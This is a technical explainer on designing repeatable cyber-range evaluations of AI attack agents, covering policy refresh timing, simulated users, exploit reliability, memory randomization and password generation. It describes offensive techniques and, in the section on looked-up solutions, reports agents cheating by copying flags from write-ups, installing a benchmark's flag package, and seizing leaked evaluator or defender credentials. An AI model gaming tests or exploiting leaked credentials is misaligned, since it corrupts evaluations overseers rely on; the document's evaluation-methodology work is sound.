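Windows machines apply Group Policy at startup and then refresh it every 90 minutes plus a random delay of 0 to 30 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Group Policy refresh interval for computers*. Microsoft's *Background Refresh of Group Policy* gives the same figures and notes that some settings, such as redirected folders, change only when a user logs on. Domain controllers refresh it every 5 minutes by default, according to Microsoft's *Group Policy refresh interval for domain controllers*.

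An intruder who gains control of a policy can change settings on every machine it covers, but each machine applies the change only when it refreshes. If a range takes 10 minutes to pass its checks and the agent then has one hour, no workstation refreshes in the background during the run, so the attack can work only on domain controllers and on machines that restart. In a run of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, a workstation refreshes eight or nine times. The random part of each interval adds to the last, so the time of the eighth refresh has a standard deviation of about 24 minutes, and fixing the time of the first refresh does little to make later ones repeatable.

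Domain controllers also copy changes to each other. This usually takes less than a minute within one office, but if administrators have set up two offices as separate sites, changes are copied between them every three hours by default. If an agent gives an account new rights through one domain controller, a controller at another site may deny the account those rights until the change arrives.

### Events that an attack needs

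When an administrator logs on to a server interactively, for instance through a remote desktop, Windows usually keeps tickets or other credentials in memory for that session, and an intruder who already controls the server can take them. Only opening a shared folder on the server generally leaves no comparable credentials there. A simulated administrator therefore has to use the right kind of logon at the right time.

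Phishing needs someone to open a link or an attachment. In one session reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent sent 21 phishing emails to a network with no simulated users to open them, and it compromised no machines. Phishing could not have worked without such users, but adding them might not have changed the result, because the agent also faced strong passwords and limits on logon attempts.

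Scheduled jobs can also give an intruder a way in. Backup and maintenance scripts often run with high privileges. If an ordinary account can change a file that one of these scripts executes, an intruder's change takes effect with those privileges at the next run. The name-resolution attacks described earlier likewise need a user or program to look up a name that DNS can't resolve.

Events such as scheduled jobs and user logons add variance, because the agent may or may not be in the right place when they happen, but leaving them out biases the results by giving the agent fewer ways in. How much the timing matters depends on the attack. An agent that changes a job's file can work on something else, as long as the job runs before the agent's budget is used up, but an agent that watches a server for a logon has to be watching when it happens.

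### Catching a periodic event

Suppose a maintenance account logs on to a server every 15 minutes and leaves credentials there only briefly. An agent that has taken over the server watches for 5 minutes and then gives up. If its arrival falls at a random point in the 15-minute cycle (the phase), it catches a logon with probability 5/15 = 1/3. More generally, if events occur every T minutes, leave a usable trace for D minutes, and the agent watches for L minutes, the probability is

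min(1, (L + D) / T)

If the credentials in the example stayed in memory for 4 minutes, the agent would catch them with probability (5 + 4)/15 = 60%.

Suppose the evaluators fix the phase so that the logons happen 15, 30 and 45 minutes into every run. An agent that always arrives at minute 42 catches the minute-45 logon every time, while one that always arrives at minute 47 gives up at minute 52 and catches none. Twelve runs would then show either 12 catches or none, although the average across phases is 4.

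This requires the agent to arrive at nearly the same time in every run. If its arrival time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the probability of a catch is between 27% and 40% whatever phase the job is pinned to. Arrival times in a long test probably vary by hours, so pinning a job that runs every few minutes has almost no effect on the success rate.

The variance formula from the first section gives the same result. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of runs in which it catches the logon and 30% of the others. If it always arrives at the same time and the phase is random, its overall success rate is 47% and the phase accounts for about 22% of the variance. If the arrival time has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the phase accounts for only about 0.2%. Catching the logon still helps the agent just as much, but whether it does so now depends mostly on when it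 arrives, so pinning the schedule barely reduces the variance.

Rare events are different because even a spread of several hours is short compared with a day. If a backup happens once a night and a run starts at a random time of day, a 5.3-hour run, like GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest on Zero Energy, has a 22% chance of including the backup. A 15.4-hour run has a 64% chance, and a 42.6-hour run, GPT-6 Astra's median, always includes it. If all runs start at 09:00 and the backup is at 02:00, only runs longer than 17 hours include it.

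Evaluators can space the phases evenly across runs, which avoids the bias of a fixed phase and much of the scatter of a random one. With twelve runs and a 15-minute interval, they shift the logons by 1.25 minutes from one run to the next. An agent with a fixed arrival time then catches exactly 4 logons in the twelve runs. With independent random phases, that number would have a standard deviation of 1.6.

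### How model speed changes the result

An agent's arrival time depends on how fast its model responds. Suppose the agent needs 40 commands to reach the server, and each takes 30 seconds including the model's reply. It arrives at minute 20, watches for five minutes, and misses the logons at minutes 15 and 30. If the provider's servers are less busy and each command takes 20 seconds, the same agent making the same decisions arrives after 13 minutes and 20 seconds and catches the logon at minute 15. At 10 seconds per command, it leaves before minute 12 and misses both logons. Faster responses can therefore raise or lower the success rate.

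A token budget doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't fix the length of the run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests on The Last Ones with five independent runs and budgets of up to 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians on Zero Energy were 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours, which suggests a rate of about 4.7 million tokens an hour. At that rate, a budget of 100 million tokens lasts about 21 hours, so a run that starts at a random time and uses the whole budget has an 88% chance of including a nightly job. At twice the speed, the budget lasts half as long and the chance falls to 44%.

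Some of this effect is realistic, since a real intruder with a faster model also reaches each machine sooner. But the effect also depends on the provider's load on the day of the test, which isn't a property of the model. Evaluators can reduce the load's influence by holding back quick replies until a set minimum time has passed, though this makes runs longer. It doesn't help with replies that are slower than the minimum, so evaluators should also log when each command started, to check whether an agent that missed an event was in the wrong place or merely late.

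### Simulated users in SOCBED

Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, built SOCBED, an emulated company network with simulated users whose behaviour researchers can repeat. Each Windows client runs a program with three modules, which work at the same time:

- The web module opens the Firefox browser, searches the web or visits a page from a list, follows random links with random pauses, and closes the browser until the next session.
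- The mail module checks the inbox regularly and opens every link and attachment it finds. It also writes to other clients and to an outside address that answers each message.
- The file module creates, reads, moves, copies and deletes files in one folder.

Each module is a finite-state machine that moves between a fixed set of states, such as idle or browsing, by set rules. For random choices, the module uses a pseudo-random generator with a configurable seed. Each client mixes its own ID into the seed so that clients sharing a seed don't all visit the same pages in the same order. Each client still makes the same choices in every run with the same seed.

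Researchers can let simulated users browse live websites, which is more realistic, or pages on a server inside the network, which is easier to repeat. A live page may have changed since the last run, so the same random number can pick a different link. Isolated ranges like Zero Energy can use only the internal pages. For experiments that need stricter control, Uetz and colleagues suggest recording web traffic once and replaying it through a proxy.

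The seed controls what the users choose but not how long each action takes. If a page takes two seconds longer to load in one run, everything that module does afterwards may happen two seconds later. The seed also doesn't cover the operating system's background jobs, which made the logs differ between runs even when Uetz and colleagues scripted all user and attacker activity. They name update checks as one cause, which depend on the time of day and on which updates are available. They recommend turning off internet access if the differences harm an experiment.

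SOCBED's mail module makes phishing too reliable for a test of attackers, because the simulated employee opens everything. Giving each user a random chance of opening each message would be more realistic, but then an agent that sends one extra email can change all the later random choices. Fixed roles avoid this problem. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes five kinds of simulated user, two of which are "victims" who may click a phishing link or unknowingly start malware. Evaluators can use a seed to choose the careless employees before the run starts, and the agent then has to find one.

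### GHOSTS and similar frameworks

GHOSTS, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, offers a wider range of behaviour. Updyke, Dobson and colleagues designed it for military exercises in which human trainees shouldn't be able to tell simulated colleagues from real ones (*GHOSTS in the Machine*, 2018). Its users browse, run commands, email each other and edit office documents. The original version did this by controlling the same applications a person would use. Each user follows a timeline, which is a script of what to do and when (cylab.be, *Simulate user activity with the GHOSTS framework*).

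GHOSTS is still under active development and reached version 9 in 2026. CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework* describes random delays between timeline actions and optional language models that let simulated users chat and write content. Individual modules add other random choices. For example, if a timeline for Windows administration lists several commands, GHOSTS picks one at random in each cycle, according to CMU SEI's *Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) Configuration*. Evaluators who need repeatable runs can give the users specific or looping actions instead of random ones, turn off the language models, and generate the timelines from a seed.

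The lightweight client, GHOSTS Lite, produces web requests and files without starting a browser or an office program. CMU SEI's *GHOSTS LITE* recommends it for exercises in which participants have no access to the users' machines. An intruding agent does gain access, and on a machine running GHOSTS Lite it would find no open browser session and no program that opens attachments. GHOSTS Lite can provide background traffic, but machines on an attack path need the full client.

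Another framework, Droids, separates the random parts of a user's behaviour from the rest. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes its three kinds of job: one performs basic actions, another adds random variation, and a third controls the order of jobs and runs them in parallel. A profile sets how often a user is active, the share of traffic that is web browsing or file sharing, and the amount of timing jitter. Evaluators could run the same network with several jitter settings to see how much jitter affects the results.

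### Tying the schedule to the clock, the run or the agent

Evaluators can tie scheduled activity to the time of day, to the start of the run, or to the agent's progress.

A schedule that follows the time of day, with employees arriving in the morning and backups running at night, most resembles a real company's. But the result then depends on the hour at which evaluators start the run. If they start every run at 09:00, the agent always has a full working day ahead of it, while a real intruder may prefer to begin on a Friday evening. Starting at different hours solves this but adds variance, especially in short runs.

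Tying events to the start of the run makes them easier to repeat. In *ACTING* (2026), a platform that links cyber ranges for training, the organisers set each simulated user's actions and their times before an exercise begins. Evaluators can make events equally repeatable by giving every run the same fictitious start date and time, as described in the section on clocks, and the range still appears to follow the time of day. Timing events from the start of the run is unrealistic because a company's schedules don't depend on when an intruder arrives. In a freshly booted range, a job due 15 minutes after boot also runs on every server at once, which can overload the host. A seeded offset for each machine spreads the jobs out.

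In a schedule tied to progress, an event happens when the agent reaches a certain point. For example, the simulated administrator logs on to a server ten minutes after the agent takes it over. This removes the effect of model speed and guarantees that the agent has a chance to exploit the event. But a real administrator's logons don't depend on an intruder's progress, so the test no longer measures whether the agent keeps watching long enough or gets there in time. The trigger also requires a known attack path. In a range with no planted path, like Zero Energy, the agent may get in by a route that never sets off the trigger.

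GHOSTS supports all three kinds of schedule because its simulated users can wait for a set time or a network event. ACTING also lets trainers change the users' timelines during an exercise. This helps a struggling trainee, but in an evaluation it would give some agents help that others didn't get.

For most tests, it is best to schedule events relative to the start of the run and draw their times from a seed, using the same set of seeds for every agent. Simulated users should still keep plausible working hours, and rare events that an attack path depends on should happen more than once within the budget. Evaluators can reserve events triggered by the agent's progress for separate tests of a single step, such as whether the agent can use a logon it is certain to see.

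### Defenders that run on language models

Real companies also have people and programs that respond to intruders. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the institute's ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has since added endpoint protection. Some researchers have put a second AI agent in the network to defend it.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that such defenders cut attacker success to between 0 and 55%, but that range excludes the weaker set-ups. With one defender on a single machine, a Claude Opus 4.6 attacker captured 4 of 6 hidden flags on a small network. On a larger network it captured 18 to 21 of 30, compared with 20 when there was no defender. When defenders could reach every machine, the attacker captured none. On the larger network, the defenders did this by blocking connections until every server was unreachable,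 which would also have stopped employees from working.

That kind of defence is disruptive when the network has simulated users. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on a 37-machine network with simulated users and scored them on a cost that included disruption to the company. A defender with hand-written rules stopped the attack effectively, but its cost was high because it acted on every alert. Five human defenders had the lowest total cost, partly because they handled false alarms better. If ordinary activity can cause a false alarm, the users' schedule can also determine which machines a defender shuts down and when.

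The 55% seems to come from an enterprise range where the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines without a defender and 6 with one. But an earlier session without a defender had also ended at 6, because the workstations crashed. With so few sessions, the drop could be due to variation in the range. The attack took 12 hours with the defender instead of 4, which suggests the defender slowed it down. The defender also opened a new way in. It changed the administrators' passwords, and the monitoring system recorded the commands it used. The attacker found one of the new passwords in those records and took over the domain.

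A defender based on a language model adds the randomness of model sampling to the range. Fixing its sampling seed doesn't make it repeatable, because the attacker acts differently in each run, so the defender reads different logs. Even with identical logs, small numerical differences on the provider's servers can change one word of the output and then everything that follows. For this reason, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* recommends statistical evaluation rather than single runs.

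Evaluators can control part of this variance. On the commercial ranges in that study, the defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began. The attacker can't affect this period, so evaluators can repeat it several times, save a snapshot each time, and use a seed to choose which snapshot a run starts from. Starting several runs from each snapshot would let them measure how much the preparation matters. With only one snapshot, any mistake in the defender's preparation, such as an overlooked password, would carry over to every run, as a wrong firewall profile would.

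## Race conditions and memory layout in the attacked software

A race condition exists when a result depends on which of two operations happens first. For example, two programs might book the same meeting room through a shared file, each checking that ten o'clock is free before writing its booking. If the second program reads the file before the first writes to it, both find the hour free, and the later write replaces the earlier one. If each program takes 2 milliseconds between reading and writing, and both start at random moments within the same minute, they collide about once in 15,000 times. If a scheduler starts both at exactly 02:00, they may collide on most nights.

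Accidental races can occur in a range's own services. Suppose two of the evaluators' setup scripts add accounts to the same configuration file. In some runs, one script overwrites the other's entry, and the attack path may depend on the lost account. A file lock, which makes the second script wait for the first, prevents the overwrite without removing anything that real intrusions use.

Other races are the vulnerability the agent is supposed to find. A program with administrator rights may check that a user has permission to change a file, then open the file by name. If someone swaps the file in between, the program changes a file the user had no permission to change. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes three races between a check and a later use among its 20 tasks on the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A lock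 in the right place would close such an attack path, so evaluators should generally leave races in the software as the vendor shipped it and fix only those in their own scripts.

### Why an exploit works only some of the time

An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to make software do something its developers didn't intend. An unchanged exploit can succeed in one attempt and crash its target in the next, even without any randomness in the model.

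Scheduling is one cause of nondeterminism. The operating system divides processor time among threads, the separate sequences of instructions that programs run, and can interrupt a thread at almost any moment. An exploit for a race condition works only if two threads reach particular points at nearly the same time, sometimes less than a microsecond apart.

Many exploits also depend on memory layout, working only if certain data ends up in a certain block of memory. Programs and the kernel take these blocks from a pool called the heap and return them when they finish. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's heap, so an unrelated program can take the block first. Each processor also has its own list of free blocks, so an exploit can fail if the scheduler moves it to another processor halfway through.

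Address space layout randomization (ASLR) deliberately adds uncertainty by moving code and data to unpredictable addresses, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address usually crashes the program it attacks. However, Thompson (2020) explains in *Six Facts about Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows* that ASLR moves a whole program or library as a unit, so one leaked address can reveal its position. An exploit that first obtains such a leak no longer has to guess the addresses it needs there.

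### When Linux and Windows choose new addresses

| What moves | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Stack and heap of a program | At each start | At each start |
| Program code and libraries | At each start | Reliably only at each boot |
| Kernel | At each boot | At each boot |

On Windows, the kernel picks an address for a program or library when something first uses it, and later copies get the same address even if another user starts them. Thompson found that Windows 10 may keep the address for a while after the last copy closes. Symantec (2007) measured Windows Vista and found that stack and heap locations changed each time a program started, but code locations changed only after a reboot.

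Address space layout randomization (ASLR) has exceptions on both Linux and Windows. Linux moves the main program only if its developers built it to run at any address. A Linux server that creates worker processes by copying itself gives every worker the same layout. On Windows, programs have to opt in to ASLR unless an administrator forces it on, according to Microsoft's *Clarifying the behavior of mandatory ASLR* (2017). The old software that range builders install for its vulnerabilities may therefore have fixed addresses.

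The choice of hypervisor can also disable randomization of the kernel's address, which Linux has enabled by default since version 4.12 in 2017. *KASLR in the age of MicroVMs* (Holmes, Waterman and Williams, 2022) found that Amazon's Firecracker and similar lightweight hypervisors skipped the boot stage that randomizes the address. A range built on a hypervisor that skips this stage would lack the defence in every run, with no error reported.

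### Measurements of exploit reliability

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed measurements in *Playing for K(H)eaps*. They collected public exploits for 17 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, removed any features meant to improve reliability, and ran each baseline version 5,000 times in a virtual machine with two processors. They then repeated the test while a web-server benchmark kept the processors about 81% busy. An attempt ended when the exploit succeeded or the kernel crashed.

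The average success rate was 52% on the idle machine and 26% on the busy one. Load lowered the rate for 15 of the 17 exploits, in one case from 96% to 0.3%. It raised the rate for the other two, though the idle figure for one of them is unreliable because many attempts timed out. On each processor, other activity used blocks of one common size about once a second when the machine was idle and almost 58,000 times a second when it was busy.

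Much of this unreliability was avoidable. When Zeng and colleagues combined several stabilizing methods, average success rates rose to 97% on idle machines and 85% on busy ones. An agent's skill therefore affects how much the range's randomness matters. A capable agent may write an exploit that works under almost any load, while a weaker agent's exploit for the same flaw may work only on an idle machine.

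These figures are for version 4.15 of the Linux kernel, released in 2018, and vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2018. Linux developers have since added defences that randomize the heap itself. Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays researchers for Linux kernel exploits, has offered a $10,000 bonus for exploits that work in at least 90% of runs, or at least 70% on a system with heap randomization.

AI agents can now write reliable kernel exploits too. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never solved Zero Energy, write exploits for Android's version of the Linux kernel. It produced 17 that worked, and the researchers ran each one ten times on freshly booted virtual machines. The median success rate was 90%. Seven exploits worked every time, and the two least reliable worked three times and once.

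Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of an exploit's success rate. The rates also reflect the model's further work on five exploits that had started below 80%. This work cost $7.76 for one exploit and raised its successes from four to ten. For another, it cost $305, and the exploit still worked only three times. Shehada and Qian attribute the differences in success rates mainly to whether an exploit has to win a race and whether it can safely retry after losing one.

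For whole agents, the spread in results also includes variation from model sampling. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on 25 Linux kernel tasks, with sample code that triggered each vulnerability. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks per run and 21 at least once, so it solved many tasks in some runs but not others. The benchmark starts a clean virtual machine for each attempt and draws new check values at each boot, but the results can't show how much of the spread came from the machines.

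### Several steps and repeated attempts

Small failure rates add up along an attack path. If an intrusion needs three independent steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the whole path succeeds with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34%. If the agent can try each step twice, the chance per step rises to 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and the chance for the path to 75%.

The steps may not be independent, because one busy host can affect all three. If each step succeeds 90% of the time on quiet days and 50% on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common, each step still averages 70%. The path then succeeds in (0.9³ + 0.5³)/2 = 43% of runs, while multiplying the averages gives only 34%.

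The number of attempts an attacker gets often depends on what happens after a crash. A failed kernel exploit can bring down the whole machine. Windows restarts by default, while Linux stays down after a kernel panic unless an administrator has configured it to reboot. In a range where nobody restarts crashed machines, one failed attempt can block the attack path through that machine for the rest of the run.

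The restart policy of an ordinary service limits how often an agent can retry an exploit that crashes it. An exploit that works 10% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding within five attempts and a 90% chance within 22. By default, systemd refuses to restart a service that has already started five times in ten seconds. An agent that crashes the service twice a second soon reaches this limit, while one that waits three seconds between attempts can continue indefinitely. The same exploit can give different results depending on how quickly the model responds.

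Restarting a crashed service doesn't always move it to a new address. For 32-bit programs, Windows chooses among only 256 positions, according to Thompson. An attacker needs at most 256 guesses if the service returns to the same address after every crash, because each failed guess rules out one position. If the service gets a new address each time, 256 guesses have only a 63% chance of succeeding. For 64-bit programs there are at least 131,072 positions, so guessing takes hours even at ten attempts a second and creates a lot of noise for defenders to notice.

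Services, like the containers described earlier, should follow the company's restart rules. Evaluators should also log every crash so they can tell whether the attacker chose a bad target or was unlucky.

### One memory snapshot, one layout

A memory snapshot preserves the addresses already in use. When evaluators start twelve runs from the same snapshot, the kernel and running services have the same addresses in every run, as do the shared libraries on Windows. A developer on the Kata Containers mailing list (2018) argued that cloned virtual machines lose the benefit of ASLR because much of their memory layout is identical.

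Programs that start after the restore can still get new addresses on Linux. The kernel chooses these with its random number generator, which the snapshot also copies. Chalios (2022) describes VMGenID, a feature that notifies Linux of a restore so that it can reseed the generator. Reseeding doesn't move anything already in memory. The arrangement of free blocks also starts out the same in every run but begins to diverge as soon as the machines resume work.

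The shared layout makes the runs less informative than they look. Suppose the two equally likely states in the first section's example, with success rates of 90% and 30%, are two memory layouts. The variance is then 0.09 between layouts and 0.15 within them. If evaluators divide n runs equally among m snapshots from separate boots, the variance of the average success rate is

0.09/m + 0.15/n

Twelve runs from one snapshot give a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.14 for twelve separate boots. The twelve runs from one snapshot are equivalent to about 2.3 independent runs, and adding more from the same snapshot cannot bring the standard error below 0.3. Three runs from each of four snapshots reduce it to 0.19, equivalent to about seven independent runs.

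A single snapshot can also hide a fault in the evaluators' solution script. If the script's author copied a memory address from that snapshot, the script passes every check on the snapshot but fails on the next fresh boot.

### Repeatable runs or fresh draws

Turning off ASLR makes exploits more repeatable but also much easier. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested agents on real vulnerabilities with standard defences off, then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on. For ordinary programs, Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 107 to 25 and GPT-5.5's from 71 to 10. The defences included another protection besides ASLR, and some solved tasks might have failed the second time anyway, so ASLR didn't necessarily cause the whole drop. But the drop is large enough that evaluators shouldn't disable ASLR on software that normally has it.

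Forcing each machine to use one processor can bias the results in either direction. *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat* (2006) measured attacks on file races in two text editors. Success against vi rose from a few percent on one processor to almost 100% on more than one for the smallest files, and success against gedit rose from almost zero to 83%. Memory exploits can instead become easier on one processor, because the scheduler can no longer move them to another. Zeng and colleagues found that confining exploits to one processor helped 15 of the 17 on an idle machine. Evaluators should therefore use a realistic number of processors, keep it the same in every run, and limit contention on the host.

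Even a realistic virtual machine can differ in timing from physical hardware. Shehada and Qian had the model adapt nine of its exploits to Pixel phones. Twelve of 14 trials succeeded, and both failures involved the same vulnerability on a Pixel 9, where threads ran with different timing.

Restarting services before a run gives them new memory addresses on Linux but leaves the kernel where it is. On Windows, even the services may return to their old addresses. A full reboot randomizes all of these addresses again, but it takes a few minutes and requires another round of readiness checks. The results will vary more than those from one snapshot, but they will reflect the range of layouts an intruder could meet.

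If rebooting before every run takes too long, evaluators can save snapshots of several separate boots and use a seed to assign them to runs, as they can for an AI defender's preparation. In principle, they could also use a seed to choose the kernel's address. Holmes and colleagues moved that choice from the Linux kernel to the hypervisor, which added only 4% to boot times on average, and a hypervisor could draw the address from a recorded number. Making the heap or the order of threads repeatable would still require systems that control thread scheduling.

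Evaluators can also save the exploit an agent used and rerun it on many fresh boots, as Shehada and Qian did. This needs no further model output, so a hundred repetitions require little more than machine time. The results can show whether a success came from an exploit that nearly always works or one that works one time in ten.

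## Randomized credentials and other generated values

A range's operating systems and the evaluators' setup scripts generate passwords, keys, names and documents in addition to memory addresses. A different password can make the same network easy or impossible to break into.

| Value | Usual source | What a different value can change |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' passwords | Setup script | How long guessing takes, or whether it works at all |
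| Machine-account and managed administrator passwords | Windows | Very little, because they are too long to guess |
| Keys and certificates | First boot or deployment | Whether other machines still trust the server |
| Machine and account names | Setup script | Which target looks most promising |
| Machine identifiers | Operating system or hypervisor | Job delays and network addresses |
| Document contents | Templates or a language model | Whether the agent notices a clue |
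| Flags | Setup script | Nothing, unless the agent already knows the old value |

Flags are the secret strings that prove an agent's success, like the Administrator's password hash in Zero Energy.

### Solutions that agents look up or remember

Published practice networks usually have the same names and passwords in every installation, and players post their solutions online. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, note that this can inflate a score either if the agent looks up a solution during the test or if the model memorized it in training.

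*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes a case of the first kind on Dante, a 15-machine practice network from Hack The Box. A team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 flags, but the logs showed that the agents had retrieved public write-ups. The researchers could verify only 14 flags, the same number a single agent captured in a valid run. They invalidated the 19-flag result and banned such lookups in the prompt, which reduced them. The paper recommends isolating the network or automatically tracing where each flag came from.

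Lee and colleagues saw lookups more often when they gave an agent web search on a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 cheating attempts. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other 8. Once, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags. Generating new flags for every run would have made the copied ones useless, but the write-ups would still have worked.

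Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up solutions but not from using ones it has memorized. The evidence for memorization is weaker than for lookups. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested for it on GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a free practice network with deliberate weaknesses. They expected a model that had memorized GOAD to take shortcuts, such as logging on with a well-known password it hadn't yet found, but they found no such case in their logs. However, their models, o1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024, and newer ones may have seen more GOAD solutions. A model could also remember which account is vulnerable and then attack it in the normal way, which would leave no visible shortcut.

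A few models have recalled flags in other tests. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in output from the target. Human reviewers concluded that the models had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled 9 from training. The recalled flags were less than 1% of the 1,056 recovered, but a model that remembered the method and carried it out would be counted as having solved the challenge, not as having recalled the flag.

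Lee and colleagues' results suggest a larger effect. Agents solved 14.4% of the old public challenges but only 6.3% of those in live contests, although the live ones may simply have been harder. When the researchers told two models not to use prior knowledge of the challenges, the number solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 3.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.4 if the results are independent. The instruction also told the models to avoid "any pre-trained knowledge", which may have discouraged them from using ordinary security knowledge.

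Random values don't help if evaluators leave credentials where an agent can find them. In one run described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an agent found a file with the credentials used to set up and manage the test network. It shared them with its other copies, which then spread rapidly, and the researchers excluded the run from their main results. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent read the defending agent's prompt, which contained administrator credentials for the whole network, on a machine they shared. Evaluators should search every machine image for leftover credentials before a test and keep their own files where the agent can't reach them.

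### How a password's position changes the difficulty

An attacker who has a password hash, or a Kerberos ticket encrypted with a key made from a password, can test guesses on their own machine, which is called offline guessing. Attackers usually work through a list of common passwords, so the time needed to find a password is its position in the list divided by the guessing speed.

Happe and Cito allowed their agent to use rockyou.txt, a popular list of about 14.3 million leaked passwords. At 10,000 guesses a second, finding a password takes anywhere from almost no time to just under 24 minutes, depending on its position in the list. If the evaluators choose the password at random from the list, guessing it takes 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 minutes.

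A spread of 7 minutes is small in a run that lasts many hours, but a time limit on commands can cut the search short, as the section on host load explained. Happe and Cito's program stopped each command after 10 minutes, long enough for 6 million guesses at this speed, so a single command would find 42% of the passwords on the list. If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs in which it finds the password and 20% of runs in which it doesn't, the choice of password accounts for about 35% of the variance in success. An agent that lets the search continue in the background avoids most of this effect.

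Guessing speed also depends on the encryption type. A rate of 10,000 guesses a second is plausible for the newer AES encryption in Kerberos, which is designed to make each guess slow. With the older RC4 encryption, an ordinary processor can test millions of guesses a second and finish the list in seconds, so the password's position on the list hardly matters as long as it is there.

If the password isn't on the list, the agent has to try variations, such as adding a digit or an exclamation mark. Testing 64 variations of every entry at 10,000 guesses a second takes about 25 hours, longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. This also fails against a long random password, which closes the attack path unless the agent can get the password some other way.

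*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has examples of both weak and strong passwords. On a 30-machine MHBench network, the attacker's attempts to gain administrator rights through kernel flaws failed, but the default password "ubuntu" worked. In the session with the 21 phishing emails, strong passwords that weren't on common password lists helped keep the attacker out.

Guessing is much slower when the attacker has to try each password on the company's own logon service. If an account locks after five wrong passwords and the count resets 30 minutes after the last failure, an agent that makes four guesses and then waits can try only about 120 passwords in 15.4 hours. It would reach the 100th password on its list but not the 200th, although offline guessing would find either in a fraction of a second. A one-character difference can also matter. In Happe and Cito's example, "winter2022" might work where "winter2022!"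 would fail and bring the account closer to a lockout.

A password can also be near the top of one list and absent from another. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, by Zou, An and Wang, describes a guessing program built around a language model, which can produce guesses in a different order from a fixed list. Guessing order is a particular problem if evaluators ask a language model to invent the range's passwords, because an agent that uses the same model might guess them unusually early. GitGuardian collected 8,000 passwords from 40 models and confirmed Irregular's earlier finding that such passwords are biased. An ordinary seeded generator avoids this bias.

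### Correct passwords that fail

Some characters have a special meaning in a command shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Suppose an agent finds the password Blue$Harbor7 and types it into a command on Linux without the right quotation marks. The shell treats "$Harbor7" as a reference to a stored value. If no such value exists, the shell removes that text, and the logon program receives only "Blue". The agent may conclude that the password is out of date and abandon a route that would have worked.

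If a password generator uses 72 characters, 10 of them with special meanings, about 88% of random 14-character passwords and 70% of 8-character passwords contain at least one of the 10. Not all of these passwords fail, because the effect depends on the character's position and the surrounding quotation marks.

Real intruders also have to handle special characters in passwords, so evaluators needn't remove them. But if one run has a password with a dollar sign and the next doesn't, the two runs test slightly different skills. Evaluators can avoid this by putting such a character in every generated password or in none.

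The same characters can break the setup scripts. A script might create an account with the truncated password "Blue" but write the full password into the configuration file that the agent is supposed to find. The agent then can't log on with the password it finds. To catch this, evaluators should test each logon using the password stored where the agent would find it.

### Random administrator passwords in real companies

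Companies also randomize passwords. Every Windows machine has a local administrator account, and companies that install all their machines from one image may have the same password on each. An intruder who takes over one workstation can then use its administrator password, or just the hash, on the others.

Windows Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS) gives each machine its own random local administrator password and stores a copy in Active Directory or Microsoft's cloud directory. By default, the password has 14 characters and includes upper-case and lower-case letters, numbers and special characters, according to the University of Illinois' *Active Directory, Local Administrator Password Solution*. It expires after 30 days unless administrators set a different period, from 1 to 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Configure policy settings for Windows LAPS*. Letters and digits alone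 allow 62¹⁴, or about 10²⁵, passwords, which would take almost 400,000 years to try at a trillion guesses a second.

If a range has 40 workstations and its builders replace LAPS's per-machine passwords with one shared password to simplify debugging, an agent that takes over one workstation may be able to log on to the other 39, which a well-run company would have prevented. The runs become more alike, but they are all too easy. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes a military scenario in which an attacker that faced no defender cracked one shared administrator password and gained access to six Linux machines it hadn't been able to enter before.

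Evaluators can leave the passwords from LAPS random and unseeded, because guessing them is hopeless whatever their values. To build in a weakness here, they can give an ordinary account permission to read the stored passwords. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) includes this kind of misconfiguration among the known attacks on Active Directory.

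Restoring a snapshot can still lead to password changes during a run. If evaluators restore a 40-day-old snapshot and correct the clocks, all passwords with the default lifetime will have expired, and Windows will soon replace them. A solution script that contains an old password then fails, as does an agent that stole one just before the change. UT Austin's *What is Windows LAPS?* explains that a machine must reach a domain controller to store its new password in Active Directory, so machines may also change their passwords at different times. Evaluators can force the change before the run or use a newer snapshot.

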